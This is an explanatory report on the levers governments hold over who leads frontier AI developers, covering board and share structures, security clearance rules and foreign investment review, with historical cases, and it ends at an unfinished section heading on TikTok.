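# How governments can influence who leads frontier AI developers

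## Who chooses the leaders of AI developers, and what counts as a government lever?

Frontier AI developers are companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their competitors include Meta and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI firm xAI. The leaders of these companies (chief executives, directors and a few other senior people) decide what to train, what to release, whom to sell to and how tightly to guard what they build.

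No government controls any of these companies, and American law gives no official a general power to appoint or dismiss a chief executive. Governments can still affect who gets the job by granting or refusing security clearances, reviewing foreign investments, licensing exports, awarding or canceling contracts, buying shares, and sometimes making a phone call. A lever is any such power, or any dependence of the company on the state, that lets a government affect who holds a leadership post or what that person may do in it.

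Most levers affect the leader indirectly. The government makes it harder or easier for the company to operate, and someone with authority inside the company then decides whether to change the leader. Who has that authority varies widely between developers.

### How companies ordinarily choose their leaders

Shareholders own a corporation, and most shares carry a vote in electing its board of directors. The board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can fire them. The chief executive picks most of the other executives. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's companies, puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. It also ordinarily lets shareholders remove a director by majority vote without giving a reason.

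Directors owe the company fiduciary duties, which means they must act with care and put its interests ahead of their own. A shareholder who thinks they have breached these duties can bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf in which any damages go to the company.

Technology founders often depart from this arrangement by creating several classes of shares with unequal votes, so that they can sell most of the company and keep most of the votes. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class, according to figures Lichtenberg cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). If one person or group has more than half the votes for directors, Nasdaq treats the business as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the requirement that most directors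 be independent.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. This changes what directors may consider when they judge a chief executive, but not who elects the directors.

### Who holds the power now

Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed every director of OpenAI Group, the business that makes ChatGPT, and it can replace any of them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required that power before they allowed the reorganisation. The Foundation owned only 26% of the shares at that point, while Microsoft owned roughly 27% and employees and other investors owned the rest.

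Investors can influence who sits on OpenAI's board only by removing directors. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by advocates who had opposed the original plan. If every share votes equally, the Foundation's 26% could not block such a vote alone, but if the Foundation opposed removal, about nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then fill the empty seats.

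The bigger weakness is probably that the two boards have nearly the same members. Altman, the chief executive, sits on both. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the computer scientist Zico Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also serve at the Group. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He may observe the Group's board but not vote on it. Kolter and Christiano both sit on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. Kolter testified in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. So the Foundation can limit what OpenAI's chief executive does without changing who holds the job.

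A board with the legal right to dismiss a leader may also be unable to make the dismissal last. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him had left the board. Any government hoping to work through OpenAI's board would face the same staff and investors.

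OpenAI's arrangement may change. Altman ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 (Revell, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*), and the company now aims to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation will keep its right to appoint and remove directors after the listing.

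Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is already listed on the stock market. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers got almost no say in who runs the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure that American companies file before such a sale, that power rests in two special shares, which carry no claim on profits.

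Anthropic's Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, but the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The Class F share belongs to a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own together. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding these powers together, because the trust has a right over most board seats, while the founders have a majority in ordinary shareholder votes.

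On paper, directors the trust picked could dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its seven founders, even if the other founders objected. It is hard to judge how firm this power is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Three weeks earlier, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such override in the company's charter at the time, and presumed that any mechanism for dismantling the trust was in the trust's own agreement, which was not public.

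Empty seats also affect the balance of votes. Before the listing, the board had seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill, and loops noted that one of those four had been vacant since a resignation in May. That left the trust's appointees with three of six votes. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, except on matters where he had a conflict of interest, which would surely include his own dismissal.

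Unlike the trust's control, the founders' control has an end point. Lichtenberg explains that the Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's.

SpaceX is the plainest case of personal control. It merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models, before listing in June 2026, so Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. He held 85.1% of the votes when the company filed to go public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). His Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the public's carry one. Class B shareholders also vote separately to elect a majority of the board. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its filing, states that Musk elects the remaining directors too for as long as he holds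 most of the combined vote. In a letter to the company, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that Class B shareholders' separate right to elect directors would last as long as a single Class B share existed.

Beyond having unequal votes, SpaceX lets only its Class B shareholders remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. The board therefore cannot dismiss him. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this arrangement "not common", because boards usually keep that power for themselves. Other investors also have little recourse in court. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and its bylaws now bar anyone with less than 3% of the shares from bringing a derivative suit, according to Fortune (2026).

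Founders gained control of Google and Meta earlier and by a more conventional route, through shares with ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019, but together they could still replace Alphabet's chief executive, while Zuckerberg is both Meta's controlling shareholder and its chief executive. Google DeepMind is a unit inside Alphabet, and its head answers to Alphabet's management, so an official who wanted a different person in that job would need to persuade one executive, without a shareholder vote.

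### What a government can do to a leader

Former officials often hold governance roles at these companies. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, is on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Richard Fontaine, one of Anthropic's trustees, runs a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain. A lever exists when the government itself can change who leads a company, and their presence alone does not give it that power. OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trustees choose their own new members, and a director who used to work for the government has no legal duty to it.

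A government can influence who leads an AI developer in five ways. The most direct is to name the leader itself, which usually requires a share or statute that carries a right of appointment. More often, a government can veto the company's candidate, and the company has to propose someone else. A government can also remove a sitting leader, or make keeping the leader so damaging to the company that the board removes them. It can protect a leader whom directors or investors would otherwise replace, for instance by letting the board know that a contract depends on that person staying. Lastly, it can change who deals with the state, so that the chief executive stays but a colleague takes over the classified projects or the negotiations with officials.

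These effects overlap. Refusing a clearance to a candidate is a veto, but refusing one to a sitting chief executive who needs it for the job comes close to removal. A government can also more or less select a leader by vetoing the other candidates on a short list.

Levers can also be formal or informal. A formal power rests on a statute, a regulation, a contract or a right attached to a share, and using it normally produces a written decision that someone can contest. Informal pressure uses threats, requests, praise or assurances to change a company's choice without a binding order. The two are rarely separate, since a minister's displeasure matters mostly because the minister could withhold contracts and licences.

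Levers also differ in whom they target. A personal security clearance concerns one named individual, while an export licence or a contract concerns a company. A government that uses a licence or contract against a leader relies on someone inside the company to see the connection and act on it, so the result depends on who controls the company. If Washington cancelled SpaceX's contracts because it disliked Musk, only Musk himself would have the power to dismiss him. The loss would hurt him as a shareholder, and he might step back for that reason, but nobody could make him. At OpenAI, a handful of Foundation directors could respond to the same threat by changing the board and, through it, the chief executive. Anthropic's trustees could do something similar over time, but they have no money in the company, so a threat to its revenue would probably matter less to them than to ordinary investors.

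### Six tests for a lever

Whether a lever matters in practice depends on its legal basis, who can use it, how quickly it works, what it costs the company, how likely a court is to review it, and how easily it can be reversed. A hypothetical case shows how these factors work.

Northlight, a fictional AI developer, earns $400 million a year, including $120 million from its country's defence ministry. Its chief executive, Mara Voss, owns a stake in a foreign chip firm. A statute lets the defence minister suspend any supplier for up to 90 days if one of its senior people poses a security risk. The minister suspends Northlight and writes that payments will resume once Voss no longer oversees the company's work for the ministry.

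| Test | What it asks | Northlight's case |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | What authorises the act, and how far does the authority go? | The statute allows a suspension. It gives the minister no power to dismiss Voss. |
| Who can use it | Which official decides, and who else must agree? | The minister decides alone. |
| Speed | How soon does the company feel it? | Payments stop the next morning. |
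| Cost to the company | What does the company lose if it refuses? | About $30 million over 90 days, and $120 million a year if the ministry then lets the contract lapse. |
| Court review | Can a judge overturn the act in time to matter? | Northlight can sue, but the first hearing is four months away, after the suspension has run out. |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the result? | The minister can lift the suspension in a day. If the board has dismissed Voss by then, lifting it will not bring Voss back. |

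Northlight's board could hand the defence work to a deputy. Voss would stay, the payments would resume, and the government would have changed only who deals with the state. The board could also dismiss Voss, perhaps because some directors already wanted to. The suspension would then have led to a chief executive's removal, although the minister had no authority to order it. Or the company could refuse, absorb the loss of the $30 million and hope that the ministry needs its models too much to end the contract. If Voss had 60% of the votes, the board could hardly dismiss her against her will, since she could replace the directors who tried.

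Suppose the minister calls the chair of the board instead of sending a letter, and remarks that next year's renewal would go more smoothly under a different leader. No statute backs the remark. The call takes ten minutes, and the minister can deny it afterwards. Northlight has to guess how much of the $120 million is at stake, and it would struggle to identify a decision to challenge in court.

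## How do security clearances decide who may run a company?

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. In the United States, a company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, to do classified work, and it can get one only if certain senior people hold personal clearances. The government can therefore deny a chief executive a clearance and make it very costly for the company to keep that person.

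The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon agency, applies them to most defence contractors.

### How a company gets a clearance

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, according to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. The company must also need classified information for government work, which can include preparing a bid. So a developer that stays out of classified work doesn't have to put its leaders through this process.

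Once a company has a sponsor, it lists its key management personnel, the senior people whom DCSA must either clear or agree to exclude from classified matters. The list always includes three posts, although one employee can hold more than one of them. A facility security officer supervises the protection of classified material, an insider threat official runs the programme for catching employees who might leak or sabotage, and a senior management official, at most companies the chief executive, is responsible for the whole operation. eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions* describes this official as the employee with "ultimate authority over the facility's operations" who is also in charge of the company's policy and strategy.

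People in these posts need clearances at the same level as the company's, so a company that wants top secret work generally needs a chief executive with a top secret clearance. Appointing a figurehead is also hard, because under eCFR's *Procedures* the senior management official must stay fully informed about the classified operations and cannot pass accountability to a subordinate.

The list also covers officials who hold a majority of the stock or can directly or indirectly influence decisions about management or classified contracts. That plausibly includes most directors. DCSA would have to decide whether it also includes Anthropic's trustees, a harder case because they can influence management only through the directors they elect.

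DCSA can require clearances for these other people or let the company exclude them. To exclude a director, the board passes a resolution in wording that the regulation supplies. The board affirms that the director "will not require, will not have" access to classified information and does not hold a position from which they could harm the company's classified work. Most directors can accept the first condition, but the second is harder for anyone powerful to meet, because a person who sets the budget or can replace the managers can affect classified work without reading classified documents.

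Everyone who needs a clearance fills in a long questionnaire, which investigators check. Officials then weigh the findings against common guidelines on foreign ties, debts, drug use, criminal conduct and similar concerns. The eCFR rules on individual clearances allow non-citizens only a limited authorisation, in rare cases, and never for top secret or intelligence information.

DCSA may grant temporary clearances while an investigation is under way. If it withdraws the temporary clearance of a manager who needs one, the manager cannot appeal the withdrawal, and the company must remove them from the post or lose its own temporary clearance. This is about as close as the rules come to ordering a company to remove someone.

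### When DCSA refuses the chief executive

Suppose Northlight, the fictional developer from the previous section, were American and the Pentagon sponsored it for top secret work. If DCSA refused its chief executive, Mara Voss, a clearance because of her stake in a foreign chip firm, Northlight could not get its facility clearance while she was the senior management official.

Northlight's board could replace Voss. It could also name the company's president as senior management official and exclude Voss by resolution, but DCSA would have to believe that the president really had ultimate authority, which would be hard if Voss held 60% of the votes and could get the president fired.

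Northlight could instead put the defence work in a subsidiary with its own cleared managers. DCSA assesses a parent company and its subsidiary separately, and it decides whether the parent needs a clearance. If DCSA accepted the separation, Voss might keep running the parent. Northlight could also turn the work down.

A company that already has a facility clearance gets more time. If its new chief executive lacks a personal clearance, the board can temporarily exclude them from classified information while the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates, as long as a cleared employee can take over their security duties. If DCSA refuses the personal clearance, and the company neither replaces the chief executive nor reorganises, DCSA can invalidate the facility clearance. The company then cannot win new classified contracts, but it may continue existing ones if the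 awarding agency agrees. If DCSA then revokes the facility clearance, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers, described a contractor that lost its facility clearance, apparently over its choice of a new chief executive.

DCSA can also refuse a clearance to any company it judges to be an unacceptable risk to national security, even if every manager on the list has passed.

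### Foreign owners and approved directors

The government gets more say over a board when a company has a powerful foreign owner. DCSA treats a company as under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest could direct its management in a way that exposes secrets or harms classified work. A company can meet this test if a foreign government is able to influence the election of a single director.

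DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* sets out five standard remedies, which get stricter as the foreign owner's power grows.

| Remedy | The foreign owner's position | Effect on the board | Who approves the new members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director | The existing board certifies each year that the owner has no access to classified information | Nobody new joins |
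| Security control agreement | A right to a board seat, but no control | At least one cleared outside director joins | DCSA |
| Special security agreement | Effective control | Three cleared outside directors join, and the owner keeps one or two seats | DCSA |
| Proxy agreement | Effective control | Three cleared proxy holders join and vote the owner's shares | DCSA |
| Voting trust | Effective control | Three cleared trustees join, vote the shares and hold legal title to them | DCSA |

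The foreign parent usually nominates these people, and DCSA must vet and approve them before they can serve, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explained. Candidates must be American citizens living in the United States, with no earlier involvement with the company or its owner. This gives DCSA a strong veto, because a parent that keeps proposing unsuitable people puts the company's clearance at risk.

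A special security agreement lets a foreign owner keep a say in the business but not a majority on the board. The company may also need a separate government finding before it can see top secret and certain other sensitive information. Proxy agreements and voting trusts don't restrict access this way, because they exclude the owner from almost all decisions. The owner must still approve a few, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of most of the company's assets. Otherwise the proxy holders run the company as if they owned it. They alone elect the other directors, so three people approved by DCSA control who becomes chief executive.

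A proxy agreement is the strongest control over a company's board that American clearance law allows, and it applies only to companies with a foreign owner. DCSA could not use one to take Elon Musk's votes at SpaceX, for instance, because Musk is an American citizen. Foreign investors in the leading AI developers mostly hold small stakes, such as the one Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has held in Anthropic since 2025. Such stakes would more likely lead to a board resolution than to new directors.

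### Greene, Oppenheimer and Krebs

How much losing a clearance harms a leader depends largely on the employer. William Greene was vice president and general manager of the Engineering and Research Corporation, which made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 the Secretary of the Navy decided that Greene was a security risk because of alleged links to Communists, many of them through his former wife. The Navy told the company to keep him away from its classified projects. The company depended on military work and had no job for a general manager who was barred from those projects, so Greene lost his post. He later found work as a draftsman at about a quarter of the pay.

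The government had relied on statements from informants whom Greene never got to question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised the Defense Department to take away someone's job this way. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution forbade the procedure. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that gave contractors' employees written reasons, a hearing and a qualified right to cross-examine witnesses. The order is still the basis for their appeals.

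J. Robert Oppenheimer had led the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb. By 1953 he was a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission and director of the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research centre in Princeton. The commission suspended his clearance that December. After a hearing in April and May 1954, a three-member board voted two to one against restoring it. The commissioners agreed, four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

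Oppenheimer lost his influence over nuclear policy but kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study, which did not need classified access. Its trustees reappointed him in the autumn of 1954, although one of them was Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and Oppenheimer's chief opponent. He remained director until 1966. In 2022, more than half a century after his death, the Energy Department vacated the 1954 decision to revoke his clearance because the process had been unfair.

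The case most relevant to modern technology companies is that of Chris Krebs, who ran the government's cybersecurity agency until President Trump fired him in November 2020 for defending the security of that month's election. By 2025 he was a senior executive at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity firm. On 9 April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke Krebs's clearance. The same order suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with him, including SentinelOne, pending review.

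SentinelOne announced that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later, saying that the fight was his, not the company's. Because the direct loss to SentinelOne was small, the clearances alone probably do not explain his departure. In the same order, Trump also told the Justice Department to investigate Krebs, and a company that sells security software to government agencies has good reason to avoid a public quarrel with the president. The case matters for AI developers mainly because Trump put colleagues' clearances at stake over a dispute with one executive.

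### What a court will review

A leader who loses a clearance has little chance of getting a judge to restore it. The main precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a nuclear submarine base, because of past convictions and a history of drinking, then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed the proper steps, but not whether it was right to refuse the clearance. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting whether someone might betray secrets is up to the executive branch unless Congress provides otherwise.

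Lower courts have applied *Egan* widely. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an FBI agent's constitutional challenge to the loss of his clearance. The same court had earlier allowed a narrow exception in *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), which let an employee sue over false information that colleagues knowingly gave to security officials, but not over the judgement those officials then made.

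Several trial judges have distinguished revoking a clearance as punishment from ordinary clearance decisions. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of everyone at Perkins Coie, a law firm that had represented his political opponents. Judge Beryl Howell struck down the order in May. She found that the order punished the firm for its clients and views, and that *Egan* did not protect a blanket suspension made without assessing anyone individually. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, after finding that Zaid was likely to prove retaliation. Ali left agencies free to revoke it again through their normal process. The government appealed both rulings.

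The suspension at SentinelOne looks a lot like the one at Perkins Coie, so an AI developer in the same position would have a respectable case. Its case would be much weaker if officials acted against a single executive, followed the usual procedure and cited foreign contacts or drug use. A judge would then have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one, which is very close to the question that *Egan* bars courts from reviewing. Delay also favours the government, because few boards would leave a chief executive's position unsettled for the nine months or so that Zaid waited for a preliminary ruling.

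### What is public about AI developers

Several frontier AI developers do classified work. Google has a share of the Pentagon's main cloud computing contract, which covers work up to top secret. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and xAI made a similar agreement that month. Anthropic's models reached classified networks in 2024 through Palantir, a defence software company, before Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute in early 2026. SpaceX builds spy satellites through its Starshield business.

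These deals do not show which developers hold their own facility clearances, because a cleared contractor such as Palantir can install and run a model on a classified network without the developer seeing anything secret. Meta made its Llama models available to defence agencies and their contractors in 2024, and because anyone could download those models, Meta's leaders did not need to be involved. Developers have to bring their own people into the clearance system when their engineers work with classified data.

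Even less is public about the leaders' own clearances, which companies rarely announce. Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's board, once ran the National Security Agency and would have needed the highest level of access in that post, but that does not show what access he has now.

Elon Musk's clearance is unusually well documented because of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in December 2024. He held a top secret clearance but lacked access to "sensitive compartmented information", which concerns intelligence sources and methods, according to Fox Business' *Why Elon Musk doesn't have access to all of SpaceX's top secret*. SpaceX's lawyers had advised against applying for more access because officials would have asked about his contacts with foreign leaders and his past drug use, and the answers might have endangered the clearance he already had. The Daily Beast recounted that Musk could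 not enter the classified Starshield facilities or learn some details of the satellites his rockets carried.

The rules on key management personnel allowed Musk to remain chief executive of SpaceX, which he controlled, while colleagues handled work that he could not see. Those rules require a clearance at the same level as the facility's, and Musk had a top secret clearance. The agency that controls the information decides separately who gets access to intelligence compartments, and Part 117 does not require the senior management official to have that access for every programme.

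### Walling off a leader or giving up the work

The Starshield arrangement shows how a company can keep working with the government when its leader's access to classified information is limited. The government needed SpaceX's rockets and satellites, and enough people there held clearances for it to work with them. Musk still decided how much SpaceX invested, whom it hired and which programmes it pursued. Limiting a leader's access in this way protects secrets fairly well, but it gives the government little influence over what an AI leader decides to train or release.

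Walls that keep classified information from a company's leader work best when the leader can do without that information. A chief executive who cannot learn how an intelligence agency uses the company's model cannot judge whether that use is safe or breaks the company's own policies. The people with access then gain power at the leader's expense. If a government trusted one of them more than the chief executive, it could route its most important business through that person and perhaps help them become the natural successor.

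A company can instead give up classified work, and the regulation lets it ask DCSA to end its clearance. This may cost a frontier AI developer little. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were capped at $200 million each, while the leading developers already had annual revenues in the billions, mostly from ordinary businesses and consumers. SpaceX would lose far more, since military and intelligence launches and satellites are a large part of its business. A smaller AI company that sells mainly to defence agencies would be in roughly the same position as Greene's employer.

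A board's choice of leader therefore depends on how much classified work the company does and whether it can separate that work from the rest. Both could change. If the government classified a developer's most advanced research, nobody without a clearance could properly lead the company, and it could not avoid this requirement by dropping a contract.

### Vetting laboratory staff

Recent proposals would bring some of this scrutiny to AI developers without classifying their work. In June 2026 Trump directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists help with personnel vetting as one form these partnerships may take. The memorandum does not require companies to accept the help and does not mention chief executives or directors.

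Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes basing the depth of each employee's background check on what that employee can access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would face questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts abroad. The few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or disable its safeguards would go through something like a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks afterwards.

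The proposal uses the government's clearance criteria without requiring actual clearances. This makes sense because many leading AI researchers in the United States are not citizens and could not get an ordinary clearance. The proposal cites an estimate that roughly 70% of these researchers in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Companies already have to consider nationality in some cases, since giving a foreign employee controlled technology can legally count as an export to that person's country.

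California law makes it harder for companies to commission counterintelligence checks on their employees. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must describe the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies cannot sensibly share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation about access. That would solve the disclosure problem, but the employee, like Greene, could face a decision based on evidence they cannot examine. They could also be left without the hearing that contractors' employees have had since 1960.

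Developers have begun to do more vetting themselves. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff for security risks, and that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls on the federal government to treat security at the leading developers as a national responsibility instead of leaving it to private business decisions.

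If these checks applied to everyone with access, they would cover some leaders. A chief executive who can order engineers to copy the weights or remove a safeguard is at least as great a risk as the engineers. But under a voluntary scheme, the company would decide what to do with an unfavourable result. The security team would have to take it to the chief executive's board, and at SpaceX the board could not dismiss Musk over it.

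## What can foreign investment review require of a company's board?

Foreign investment review also covers ordinary commercial companies, so a developer cannot avoid it by staying out of classified work, as it can with the clearance system. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of nine departments and offices chaired by the Treasury secretary, conducts the American reviews. When a foreign investor wants to buy into an American company, CFIUS can attach conditions to the deal, including some that affect who sits on the board.

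### Which investments count

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Its regulations define control as the power, whether or not it is used, to decide important matters, including the appointment and dismissal of senior managers. An investor who gains the right to pick the chief executive therefore probably has control, even with a minority of the shares.

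Under a 2020 Treasury rule, CFIUS can also review some non-controlling stakes. The company must be a "TID business", which the law firm Carter Ledyard defines as one that works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or the sensitive personal data of US citizens. The stake must also give the investor at least one of access to non-public technical information, a board or observer seat (or the right to nominate someone to one), or a part in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Final CFIUS Regulations Are Effective Today* notes an exemption for "excepted investors" from a few close allies.

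A 1% stake with an observer seat can bring a deal before CFIUS, while a purely passive 9% stake usually does not. Frontier AI developers are probably TID businesses. Technology counts as critical mainly when export controls cover it, and they may cover only some AI work. But a company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users very likely holds enough sensitive data to qualify anyway.

Most filings are voluntary. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes two exceptions, both for TID businesses: when a foreign government acquires a "substantial interest", and when the business makes critical technology subject to export controls. The first generally applies only if the investor gains at least 25% of the votes and a foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor, so it does not cover most sovereign funds that buy small stakes.

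Investors cannot use a deal's structure to avoid scrutiny as easily as they once could. If a filing is mandatory, they cannot buy shares first and add the board seat after the review, because Treasury guidance quoted by LexBlog treats the deal as complete when any equity changes hands. CFIUS also used to accept summary information about many of a fund's passive investors, but Covington (2023) warned that it may now insist on details about all of them. This matters because foreign states often invest through funds.

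### From filing to forced sale

CFIUS answers a short filing, called a declaration, within 30 days. According to CFIUS, a full notice starts a 45-day review, which the committee can follow with a 45-day investigation and, in extraordinary circumstances, 15 more days. The president then has 15 days to decide any case the committee refers. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* says a deal goes to investigation if a foreign government controls it. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* says companies should expect a notice to add three and a half to five months, including preparation. The process can take longer if government funding lapses, and Mondaq described reviews resuming after a 76-day lapse.

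If CFIUS finds no unresolved risk, it clears the deal and can then reopen the case only in limited circumstances, a protection called a "safe harbor". If it finds a risk that other laws cannot deal with, it can negotiate or impose a mitigation agreement, a contract in which the parties accept conditions. It can also refer the deal to the president, who may prohibit the deal or, if it has already closed, order the buyer to sell.

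Courts can do little about the president's decision because the statute bars them from reviewing his findings. However, a federal appeals court held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that a buyer must be able to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

President Trump used this power against would-be directors in 2018. Broadcom, a chipmaker then based in Singapore, was trying to take over its American rival Qualcomm by persuading shareholders to elect a new board. CFIUS first made Qualcomm postpone the vote, according to the law firm Willkie's *The President and CFIUS Expand Exercise of CFIUS Authority* (2018). Trump then prohibited the takeover and disqualified all 15 of Broadcom's potential candidates. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited* (2018), barred Qualcomm from accepting "the nomination of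 or votes for any of the Candidates".

The order disqualified the 15 candidates because of who had nominated them, and made no finding against any of them personally. It also protected Qualcomm's existing directors from a challenge they might have lost, so a foreign investment order can keep a company's leaders in place as well as keep others out.

### Alcatel-Lucent and Sprint

CFIUS more often lets a deal proceed and adds people the government trusts. In 2006 the French telecoms company Alcatel agreed to merge with Lucent, the American owner of Bell Labs, which did classified work for the Pentagon. President Bush's order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Proposed Merger of Alcatel and Lucnet Technologies, Inc* (2006), prohibited the merger unless the companies and a new "Secure Subsidiary" signed two agreements "materially identical" to drafts the companies had already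 negotiated. One was a national security agreement with four departments, and the other was a special security agreement with the Pentagon, which is one of the clearance system's remedies for foreign ownership.

Lucent's chief executive, Patricia Russo, said the board of the subsidiary, LGS, would be "composed of three US citizens who will be acceptable to the US government", as DefenceTalk reported. UPI (2006) named them as William Perry, a former defence secretary, James Woolsey, a former director of central intelligence, and Kenneth Minihan, a former head of the National Security Agency. LGS also had its own chief executive, Ron Iverson, and handled all of the group's federal business, according to Converge Digest.

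Russo became chief executive of the merged parent. Neither Bush's order nor the companies' announcements gave the government a say over who held that job, but the government did get unusual power to revisit the merger itself. Earlier approvals had been final unless the parties had given false or incomplete information (Willkie, 2006). Bush kept the right to issue further orders until the companies signed the security agreement, which reportedly let the government reopen the deal if they later seriously breached its terms.

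When SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, bought about 78% of the American phone company Sprint in July 2013, a security agreement put a government-approved director on Sprint's main board. The agreement is not public, but SoftBank described its main conditions, and DISH Network's *CFIUS Agreement Fails to Adequately Address the Significant National Security Risks* (2013) reproduced them. DISH, a rival bidder, had a reason to find them weak.

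Sprint had to appoint an independent "Security Director", subject to the government's approval, to oversee compliance and deal with officials on security. The director had to have national security experience, "be a U.S. resident citizen, and hold appropriate security clearances". The government could also approve or reject certain suppliers of network equipment. *Softbank's Sprint Takeover Clears Security Hurdle In Deal With US* (International Business Times) cited a report that officials would also approve all four members of a security committee.

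DISH conceded that such a director was "very common" in CFIUS agreements but argued that hacking "is not often detected in the boardroom". That is a fair criticism of the arrangement as a defence against hackers, but it matters less if the director's purpose is to tell officials when the owner breaks a promise.

The job went to Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Sprint's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2014) lists Mullen as one of SoftBank's designees, so SoftBank chose the candidate and the government approved the choice. SoftBank could designate six of the ten directors, and its founder, Masayoshi Son, chaired the board. In August 2014 Sprint replaced its chief executive, Dan Hesse, with Marcelo Claure, whom SoftBank had nominated to the board earlier that year. The conditions that SoftBank disclosed did not give officials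 a vote on the change.

### TikTok's two agreements

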